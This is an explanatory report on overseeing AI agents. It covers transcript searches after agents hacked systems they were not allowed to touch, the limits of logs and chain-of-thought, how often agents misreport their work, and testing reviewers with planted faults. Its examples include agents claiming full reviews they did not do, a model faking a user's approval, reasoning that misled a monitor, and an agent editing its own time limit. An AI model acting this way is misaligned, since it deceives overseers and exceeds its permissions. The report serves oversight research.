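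Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training tasks, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

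This is much stronger evidence than the first review provided, but several limits remain:

- About 98% of the transcripts got only the first scan. If it missed the signs of internet access in a transcript, Claude never reviewed that transcript.
- The finding excludes less severe cases, and Anthropic knows that some exist. In a separate scan of recent internal tests, it found models making use of various misconfigurations, though none of these led to a break-in outside the test environment.
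- The search covered "many" evaluations unrelated to hacking, so it may have left some out. The categories that Anthropic named also don't include customers' use of Claude.
- The AISI incident involved the same Mythos 5 model but is not among the four, presumably because AISI held those transcripts. A reader who took "no other cases" to cover everything Mythos 5 had done would be wrong.

The search found all four known incidents again, which was a useful but small test. A search that detects 80% of such incidents would find all four about 41% of the time, and one that detects half would do so about 6% of the time. The search is therefore unlikely to be very poor, but this test can't show whether it is good or nearly perfect. At an 80% detection rate, it would have had a one-in-five chance of missing a fifth incident. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed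 the search, which probably made them easier to find than an unfamiliar one.

AISI's search was far smaller, but it could support a firmer conclusion about the runs it covered because AISI reviewed all 122, combining automated scans with manual analysis by experts. The July review couldn't show whether earlier agents had behaved similarly, so AISI also began auditing its past evaluations.

Unread records can also affect outside evaluators' judgments. In March 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It said its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That was reasonable, and the January case doesn't contradict it, because that case involved an earlier version in a test. But the case was relevant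 to how the model might behave, and METR couldn't consider it because nobody had found it yet.

METR is now investigating all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026, and until it does, the claim that no comparable cases exist rests on Anthropic's own search. Even then, readers may not see all of METR's evidence. For a different METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

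### What the logs made possible

Although nobody read the logs in time, they were still very useful afterwards. Without them, Anthropic could not have identified the incidents in a day, and the organisations it reached might never have learned of the intrusions. At AISI, the alert led investigators to one run, and they then used the transcripts to find out-of-scope actions in nine others. The transcripts also helped AISI work with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left behind.

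Anthropic also used the transcripts to correct its first explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. It also cautiously suggested that newer models might behave better, because the internal research model had stopped once it recognised a real company. Anthropic later restarted that model many times from the same point in the transcript. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its own claims about what Claude believed had been too strong.

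Other replays suggested that reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope might help. When Anthropic inserted the reminder just before a harmful action, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped only 40% of the time. A summary or dashboard would not have contained enough detail for this experiment.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could carry out this kind of investigation, and that legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them. A company that never reads its logs may therefore have less to report. All four incidents were first found outside the scan of 481 million transcripts, three in the review of 141,006 runs and the fourth in the batch that review had missed. Finding them took less work than gathering evidence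 that there were no more.

This also depended on Anthropic still having the transcripts. If it had kept them only for the EU AI Act's six-month minimum, the January transcript could have been gone by August.

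## Does the visible record show what the agent did?

Once people read the transcripts of the July 2026 incidents, they could work out in detail what the agents had done. Overseers often see much less, such as a closing summary, a list of commands and some of the agent's reasoning. These records can contradict one another, and even when they agree, they may leave out important actions.

### Three records of one deletion

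Suppose someone asks an agent to delete the unsigned draft contracts from a shared folder and keep the signed ones. The agent deletes every file with "draft" in its name, including a signed contract that nobody had renamed. The agent leaves three kinds of record.

| Record | What it contains | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Events captured by the surrounding system | One command deleted 41 files and finished without an error | The command ran and returned this result |
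| The agent's account of its actions | "I opened each draft and deleted the 40 unsigned ones" | What the agent reported, which may not be what happened |
| The agent's stated reasoning | "Drafts are unsigned, so I can go by the file names" | A consideration that may have influenced the agent |

The log contradicts the agent's account of how many files it deleted, and doesn't show the agent opening any of them. The agent's reasoning suggests why it might have skipped that step. Someone with all three records could tell that the account is wrong, but they would have to recover the deleted files and open them to learn that a signed contract is missing.

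The log is usually the best of the three because separate software writes it as events happen, but it can still contain the agent's own words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a destructive operation that required the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 passed the check by supplying a quotation the user had never written, so a log of that check could show an approval that nobody gave.

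### What a log can miss

If the agent deletes the contracts by running a script, the log may contain only the script's name. If a sync program then removes the same files from colleagues' laptops, those deletions probably won't appear in the agent's log. A log of successful actions can also be wrong about the outcome, as it was for the participant whose pizza cart held two items instead of three.

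Subagents' records may be stored separately from the main agent's log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had to add subagents' session records to the main transcript before they could measure which files coding agents had read. Someone who opened only the main agent's log might see a subagent's account of its work but not the work itself. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

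Logs don't record assumptions that an agent never states. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In about 27% of them, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, often because the request left something important unspecified. Some agents took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages, and each step of that work could look normal in a log.

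A search the agent never made leaves no entry in the record, so only a reader who expects an entry will notice it is missing.

Sometimes the log lacks the evidence needed to verify an agent's claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The agent saw a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files, and it reported "All clean". The checker can print that line even when it finds problems, so even a careful reader of the original log couldn't have told whether the code had passed. A later check found a formatting error.

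### How often agents misreport their work

Yang and colleagues also measured how common such reports are. They sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions, and compared each with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. Of these, 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or that went beyond what the records established. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test.

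The researchers separately examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while 13% misreported an observation, such as a quantity or the result of a check. Many of these claims described real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". An overseer would have found the tests and the push in the log, but the agent had pushed to the wrong repository, so the changes never reached the pull request that the user wanted updated.

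Smyth and colleagues tested a simpler kind of claim, that the agent had read the files it was supposed to review. They gave 12 models up to five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and made sure all the files fit in each model's context window. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 409 of those runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 213, it didn't disclose the gap, although the prompt had asked it to report how it scoped the review. It disclosed the gap in the remaining 152. Even if every agent that covered all the files also claimed a complete review, fewer than half of such claims (366 of 775) would have been true.

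The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more (77%), but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to use subagents generally improved coverage, but when reviews were still incomplete, agents failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

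These rates probably don't apply to ordinary tasks. The researchers chose large file collections with evidence spread across several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Customer-service agents make similar mistakes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of a simulated company's database. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state independently. That may explain the difference, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

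Advani then asked other AI models to identify the false successes from the transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83, so the transcripts did contain useful clues.

Other measurements vary widely. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted its actions in 0.18% of the training episodes used to compare it with earlier models.

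The low figures count only severe or clear-cut cases, while the 37% that Yang and colleagues found includes any report with at least one unsupported claim. The results are therefore compatible, even though one of the low figures comes from the same collection of sessions. The 37% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on every sentence of a report, while the low figures better indicate how often a report is badly wrong.

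There are signs of improvement. On the same training tasks, Anthropic's rate was 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6. Tang and colleagues found that misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes where developers objected, but those episodes became less common, so misreporting itself may not have increased. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that this newer model sometimes stops before finishing, but the model may end with a list of what remains, which is much easier to notice than a false "Done".

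Agents can conceal failures deliberately, but many false reports have simpler explanations. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) suggests that training favours answers that look complete, and that tools often signal failure too weakly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, agents responded to a tool failure by stating a value they didn't have or inventing a reason for withholding one. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut that rate about tenfold, so at least some misreporting seems easy to fix.

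### Does the reasoning explain the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether this reasoning explains what the models do next.

In this kind of experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the earlier work found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged the hint only 39% of the time.

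*Lie to Me* ran a similar test on newer models that anyone can download. Overall, the models acknowledged hints 70% of the time according to one automated classifier and 83% according to another. The 13-point gap shows how much the result depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Both rates are higher than R1's, but the questions, hints and classifiers differed.

Oversight also depends on which text people see. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers. Two other models had gaps of about the same size. Someone who saw only the answers would have learned very little about what influenced them.

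Hint experiments can make reasoning look either worse or better than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to consider an argument that it then states accurately. But researchers know exactly which hint they inserted, while an overseer usually doesn't know what to look for. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) warns that reading the reasoning works less well when the influence is implicit. In the deletion task, a habit of trusting file names could affect the agent's choice without appearing in its reasoning.

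### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

A model's reasoning can help someone detect a problem even when it is an incomplete explanation. In 13 evaluations across 24 environments, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone.

The case for reading the chain of thought is strongest when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out intermediate steps, because a reader may be able to follow those steps. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues whose title states that models "struggle to evade monitors" when chain of thought is necessary. If the agent had to compare clauses across 41 contracts to decide which were still drafts, its reasoning would probably reveal the rule it used, but it could apply a rule about file names without writing anything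 down.

The reader also has to be able to use the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which traces and summaries helped predict whether an answer was correct, but how much they helped depended on the reader's ability and on whether the reader could see the prompt. Reasoning can also make a monitor perform worse. Mythos 5's explanations led Anthropic's offline monitor to overlook most of the model's harmful actions.

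Newer models are not consistently easier to monitor. Anthropic found that illegible and unfaithful reasoning was slightly more common in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, but less common than in Mythos 5. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found monitorability substantially lower than in GPT-5.6. OpenAI based its findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that require less reasoning.

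### Which claims need a look at the result

A trace is most useful for showing that a particular event happened. It is much weaker evidence that nothing else happened or that the event had the intended effect.

| Claim about the deletion | Can the trace settle it? |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the deletion command | Yes, if separate software captured the event |
| The agent opened every file first | Usually, if the log includes subagents and the reader has a list of the files |
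| The agent deleted nothing else | Only if the log covers everything the agent's scripts and programs did |
| The drafts are gone | No; someone has to look in the folder |
| Every signed contract is still there | No; someone has to compare the folder with a backup or a list of signed contracts |
| The agent chose files by name | Not from its reasoning alone; repeating the task with different names would be a better test |

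Comparing reports with logs can still expose many false claims. An AI detector that Yang and colleagues built to do this found 87% of the unfaithful claims identified by their annotation, and about 91% of its alarms were correct. But the detector and the researchers relied on the same records, so these figures don't measure how many false claims the records can't expose. The researchers couldn't classify 56 of the 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected, because the records didn't establish the state of the work.

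Checking the result also requires care. Another agent in their study pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the old version.

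## How can one tell whether oversight is working?

A company can confirm that people oversee its agents without learning whether those people catch errors. To measure oversight directly, the company needs to know about errors that its reviewers missed. The most practical way to do this is to plant errors in the agents' work and check which ones the reviewers miss.

### Scoring well and catching nothing

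Most organisations measure oversight with indicators that are easy to count, but an overseer could do well on any of them without ever catching an error.

| Indicator | An overseer who scores well and catches nothing |
|---|---|
| Share of activity logged | Records every action and never opens the log |
| Dashboard views | Opens the dashboard each morning, sees that 98% of sessions "completed without errors", and closes it |
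| Number of approvals | Approves 400 requests a day without reading them |
| Reviewer confidence | Finds the agent's summary convincing and reports a confidence of 5 out of 5 |
| No reported incidents | Never looks for incidents, so has none to report |

Monitoring coverage can look excellent without showing whether the right transcripts reach human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates from Anthropic's disclosures that the company's automated monitors read between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. The monitors flag about 100,000 of them, and people review about 50. This could be a sensible use of 50 reviews if those are the right transcripts.

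A reviewer's activity is no better a guide. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their coding experiment, and one said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "fix this". Time on task and pauses did track real checking in the experiment, but if an employer rewarded long pauses, a reviewer could produce them by leaving the window open.

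An incident count includes only the incidents people have found, so a low count doesn't show that oversight is working. It is probably still the most tempting indicator, because oversight is meant to prevent incidents. Anthropic's hacking tests had no recorded incidents from January 2026 until late July, when somebody searched the transcripts and found some. A manager who rewards low counts also gives people a reason not to search.

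A low score on coverage can still reveal bad oversight, but a high score leaves open whether reviewers catch any errors.

Direct tests of human oversight remain uncommon. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for investigators who work from public information, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible use. The only directly relevant evidence in the review was a small test in which experts judged fake reports on cyber threats to be genuine as often as real ones.

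### Planting errors

A seeded fault is an error that someone inserts on purpose to see whether an overseer catches it. Examples include the dangerous command that Anthropic showed to 1,053 testers and the silent defects in the coding experiment. Whoever inserts the faults knows where they all are, and can therefore count the ones that nobody noticed.

The test result depends on where the tester plants the faults. The company described earlier recorded 95% of its agents' errors, read a fifth of those, noticed half of what it read and acted on 90% of what it noticed. If the tester plants faults in the pages that reviewers are about to read, reviewers will notice 50% of them. If the tester scatters faults at random through the agents' work, the company will stop only about 9%. Safety depends on the lower figure, but the higher one helps to show at which stage errors are missed.

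Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies have testers plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout their agents' activity and report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Their employer, Apollo Research, has already planted failures in real agent transcripts to test the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode and a similar automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who handle what such monitors flag.

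Other industries have used tests with known answers for decades. US clinical laboratories must process patients' samples alongside test samples whose results the tester knows but the laboratory doesn't. Airports have the most closely studied programme of this kind.

### Projected threats at airports

Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was projected. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the fake item, in case it also contains a real one. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), US aviation officials hoped the system would make screeners more diligent as well as record their responses.

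There is good evidence that threat image projection scores reflect how well screeners find real prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared each screener's score with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

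However, the scores exaggerated detection rates. Screeners detected a larger share of projected threats than of real items in covert tests, perhaps because some projections are too easy. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images and found that 34% looked unrealistic. Some showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

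It is much less clear whether projection improves detection. It should help in theory, because screeners see more threats and get feedback on each one. Bursts of frequent targets did help in Wolfe's experiments, but the software at the European airport added a threat to only 2.9% of bags, which is still quite rare. Screeners' scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much was due to greater skill rather than familiarity with the images. The airport replaced only about a tenth of the images each year. The study also had no comparison group working without projected threats. In an early US test plan, Maguire and Dunn asked whether projection improves and maintains detection, and the later airport data do not settle the question.

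### Errors planted in scientific papers

Researchers have recently run many seeded tests on AI systems that review scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

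Other tests gave very different rates. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two strongest systems caught between 61% and 81% of planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, while two freely available reviewers caught less than 3%. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested its system on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best detection rate was 27%. The system had recorded some of the missed errors in its working log but left them out of the final review, so a test based only on the log would have counted them as detected.

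The systems and the errors both differed, and a detection rate means little without a description of the errors. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the AI models caught nearly all of them, and it took several revisions to make the test useful.

### What makes a test fair

A realistic fault resembles the errors that agents make in ordinary work. Testers can copy past incidents, including omissions, and place them where they would naturally occur. For the expense agent, they could change the currency on a genuine claim instead of inventing an implausibly expensive dinner.

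The timing also has to be a surprise. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2019 that screeners did better in covert checkpoint tests run by staff from their own airport than in the same tests run by outsiders. At one airport, the test coordinator routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised the test because officials kept using the same bag. A separate inspection office at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, was more careful. It tested several checkpoints at once and then left, because word spreads quickly after the first test.

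Testers should record beforehand how serious each fault is and how hard it is to find. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 faults but miss all four that would have sent money to a fraudster, the overall rate of 80% does not show the most important result. Difficulty also has a large effect. In the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed, the odds of finding an item in the hardest category were about an eighth of those in the easiest. Testers also need to decide in advance which results they will exclude. TSA's inspection office required this so that nobody could later drop tests to reach a preferred result.

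Counting false alarms is essential, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted fault. Neither Litvak's test nor the airport data includes this count. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 66 of the planted errors. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers also had flaws, but nobody checked. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a better design. It measured how many of 90 planted mistakes an AI checker found, and separately had people judge 316 problems that the checker had flagged in published papers.

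Finally, a missed fault must not cause harm. If a reviewer approves a planted expense claim or backdoor, software should block the payment or keep the backdoor out of the product. Changing only the displayed text, as Anthropic did, can test a reviewer who relies on the prompt but not one who examines the result, because there is no faulty result to find.

### How many faults, and how many clean samples?

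Suppose reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted faults. The detection rate is 80%, but luck has a large influence on such a small test. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of faults, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the reviewers might miss two faults in five or fewer than one in ten. Catching only 12 of 20 in the next test would be weak evidence that they had become worse. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 74% and 85%.

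The formula treats each fault as an independent trial. Twenty copies of the same currency error provide much less information than twenty different errors, because a reviewer who recognises one copy will probably recognise the rest.

Planted faults show how well people detect errors, but not how many errors the agent makes. To estimate that, a company can check a random sample of the agent's actions. If the true fault rate is r and reviewers recognise every fault they see, the chance that n actions all look clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on r:

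r ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of 300 actions contains no faults, a company can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%.

Reviewers usually miss some faults, though. If they recognise only a share d, the limit becomes r ≈ 3/(nd).

| Share of faults that reviewers recognise | Upper limit after 300 actions with no fault found | Actions with no fault found needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
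|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 37,000 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 60,000 |
| 13.6% | 7.3% | 220,000 |

The last row uses the detection rate of Anthropic's testers. Reviewers who catch nothing would report a clean sample of any size, so a company that cites a clean sample should also give its reviewers' detection rate.

Even perfect reviewers can learn little about rare harms from a small sample. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing no harmful actions, yet an agent that takes a million actions would cause about 100 harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful action, reviewers would have to check about 30,000, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Anthropic's first three hacking incidents were even rarer, involving six of 141,006 runs. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about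 70,000 runs without an incident. Planting faults takes much less work for such rare harms because testers don't have to wait for them to occur.

### Objections to seeded tests

Planted faults may differ from natural ones. Litvak considers this the most important limitation of the paper-review test, because nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Testers also can't plant kinds of failure they haven't imagined. In the airport evidence, projection scores overstated how many real items screeners would find, but they still helped to identify the better screeners. This suggests that a company can use seeded tests to compare two review methods, even if it doesn't trust the absolute rates. It can also check whether errors that surface later resemble the ones it planted.

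The tests also take attention away from real errors. To score individual airport screeners with even modest reliability, Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projected threats per person, and nearly twice as many once most screeners were scoring close to the maximum. If a reviewer checks 40 claims a day and testers alter 2.9% of them, the reviewer would need about 86 working days to encounter 100 faults. Testing a whole team is much quicker and usually shows whether the review process works. It also avoids ranking employees on a handful of faults.

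The most worrying objection to testing overseers with planted faults is that they may learn to look for the test. Almost every threat an airport screener finds is a fake one projected onto the X-ray image, so screeners could come to search for odd-looking projections instead of weapons. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. They recommend adding covert tests with real objects. For agents, testers could vary the kinds of fault and have different people create them. AI reviewers need the same precautions, since models can also behave differently when they suspect a test.

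Knowing that tests happen may usefully make people more careful, but the measured rate then applies only while the tests continue. Testing programmes can also develop gaps. GAO reported in 2016 that nearly 14% of US airports had submitted no projection results in 2013. Software problems had kept projection switched off on some X-ray machines for long periods, and TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had submitted its results.

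### A minimum report

Five measurements would give a reasonable picture of whether oversight works. Suppose a company has 10,000 expense claims in a quarter, including 100 with faults planted at random. Its reviewers check 2,000 claims, including 20 with planted faults.

| Measure | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all work that someone checked against a requirement | 2,000 of 10,000 claims (20%) |
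| Detection rate | Planted faults caught, out of those in the checked work | 16 of 20 (80%, interval 58–92%) |
| False alarms | Share of sound claims that reviewers wrongly flagged | 5% |
| Delay | Time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to correction | Medians of 1 day, 2 days and 3 hours |
| Harm stopped | Planted faults stopped before they would have caused a loss, out of all those planted | 12 of 100 (12%, interval 7–20%) |

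The reviewers are fairly good at recognising faults, but the company would still have paid 88 of the 100 faulty claims. Eighty were never checked, reviewers missed four, and they caught another four too late. Hiring more accurate reviewers could therefore prevent only a few of these losses.

Each part of the delay needs its own figure because a fast alarm doesn't guarantee a fast response. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge in flags can also lengthen the delay. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 transcripts a week, they would need almost two years to clear the backlog.

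The report should also name the agent's version, describe the planted faults and their severity, and state who ran the test. A team that tests itself can raise its detection rate by planting easier faults.

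## What turns visibility into verification?

The company that planted faults in its expense claims would have paid 88 of the 100 faulty claims, even though its reviewers recognised most of the faults they saw. Several remedies could narrow a gap like this, and the most dependable involve checking an agent's results against a requirement that someone else wrote, using evidence that the agent didn't produce. Remedies that rely mainly on people thinking harder have a weaker record.

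### Three hundred wrong merges

Suppose a company asks an agent to merge the duplicate records in its customer database. The agent assumes that two records with the same email address belong to the same person, and merges 2,300 pairs. It is right about 2,000 of them. Another 288 pairs are couples, and the last 12 are parents and children who also share a name.

At first, the company has only a dashboard and approval prompts. An IT employee approves 46 actions, including running a merge script. The dashboard then shows 2,300 merged pairs and a session that completed without errors. The company learns of the problem weeks later, when a customer asks why her account lists her ex-husband's phone number.

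*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a more dramatic case that Fortune reported. An entrepreneur was building software on top of a contacts database with a coding agent from Replit. He had written key constraints in capital letters, but on the ninth day the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives. People are likely to notice when that many records vanish, but a wrong merge is harder to notice because it leaves one tidy record where there used to be two.

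### Requirements before the work starts

Reviewers without a standard to check the work against tend to judge whether the agent's steps seem sensible. Many people in the web-agent experiments accepted wrong answers this way. A company can give reviewers a standard by writing down what a correct result looks like before the agent starts. It can also have the agent list its assumptions.

For the database, the manager responsible for customer data writes three requirements:

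- The agent may merge two records only if the names and birth dates match.
- Every contract must stay with the person who signed it.
- Customers who opted out of marketing must stay opted out.

If the agent lists "same email address, same person" among its assumptions, the manager can strike it out before any harm occurs.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which splitting data analysis into editable goals and assumptions made people better at verifying and steering an AI's output. The requirements display in the web-agent study didn't help people catch more wrong answers, but its requirements were ticked off based on the agent's own account. Someone other than the agent should decide whether each requirement has been met.

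Deciding how much to specify is harder. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) studied a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary scientific tasks, such as analysing videos of fruit flies. The team debated two kinds of prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for reading the data. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run.

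The laboratory also worried that a maximal prompt might give away the solution it was meant to test. A company that just wants a clean database doesn't have this problem, but spelling out every detail could take up much of the time the agent saves. A reasonable compromise is to specify what must be true of the result and leave most of the method to the agent.

Writing a limit down doesn't enforce it. Passi and Singh recount how, in 2024, Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, ran into a time limit on its experiments. It tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Important restrictions should therefore be enforced through permissions that the agent can't change.

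### Evidence the agent did not produce

An agent that makes a mistake will usually repeat it in its summary. To find it, people need evidence other than the agent's own account, such as tests written by someone who hasn't seen the agent's work, a separate run of the task, or a direct look at the result.

Suppose the agent leaves the email assumption off its list and merges the same 2,300 pairs, but this time on a copy of the database. A colleague who hasn't seen the agent's script then compares the copy with the original.

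| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do customers' balances add up to the same total? | Yes |
| Does the database hold the same number of contracts? | Yes |
| Do any merged pairs have different names or birth dates? | Yes, 288 |

The first two checks use real data and could easily satisfy an auditor, but neither can reveal that two people were merged by mistake, because merging adds their balances together and keeps both of their contracts. The third check can reveal the mistake because it comes directly from a requirement.

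It still misses the 12 pairs of parents and children, whose names match but who each have one birth date missing from the pair. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, comparing a date with a blank gives neither true nor false, so a search for different dates skips those pairs. The agent corrects its rule and tries again, but it treats a blank date as a match. It now merges 2,012 pairs, 12 of them wrongly.

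Running the same agent again would be a weaker check, because it might repeat the same assumption. The company would learn more from a separately written merging program, since a person could look at the pairs on which the two programs disagree.

Most of the effort goes into understanding the data well enough to write a useful check. Once written, a query runs in seconds and works for the next merge too. People may also make better use of checks that take little effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when verifying an answer took less effort than working it out independently.

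Software can't find a violation of a rule that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break a program's implicit rules but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program can wrongly merge a married couple's records without crashing. When Anthropic tested four ways of using AI models to find such bugs, the simplest worked best, so agents may help with this kind of checking.

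### Proofs that nobody has to read

Formal verification is the strongest form of independent evidence. Someone states a property of a program mathematically, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the program has it. A proof checker then tests every step by the same rules. Unlike reading logs, this check doesn't depend on a person's sustained attention.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any cause a failure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of 239 test programs, Claude proved that the program would exit normally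 on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs. The work took a few weeks, whereas formal verification used to require years of expert effort.

Unlike a fuzz test, which covers only the inputs it tries, these proofs cover every input up to the size limit. But they are far too long for people to review: Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts their length at a billion lines, which would take more than 31 years to read at one line per second. Keles points out that nobody needs to review the proofs themselves. People do need to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker, because a mistake in any of these could undermine the result.

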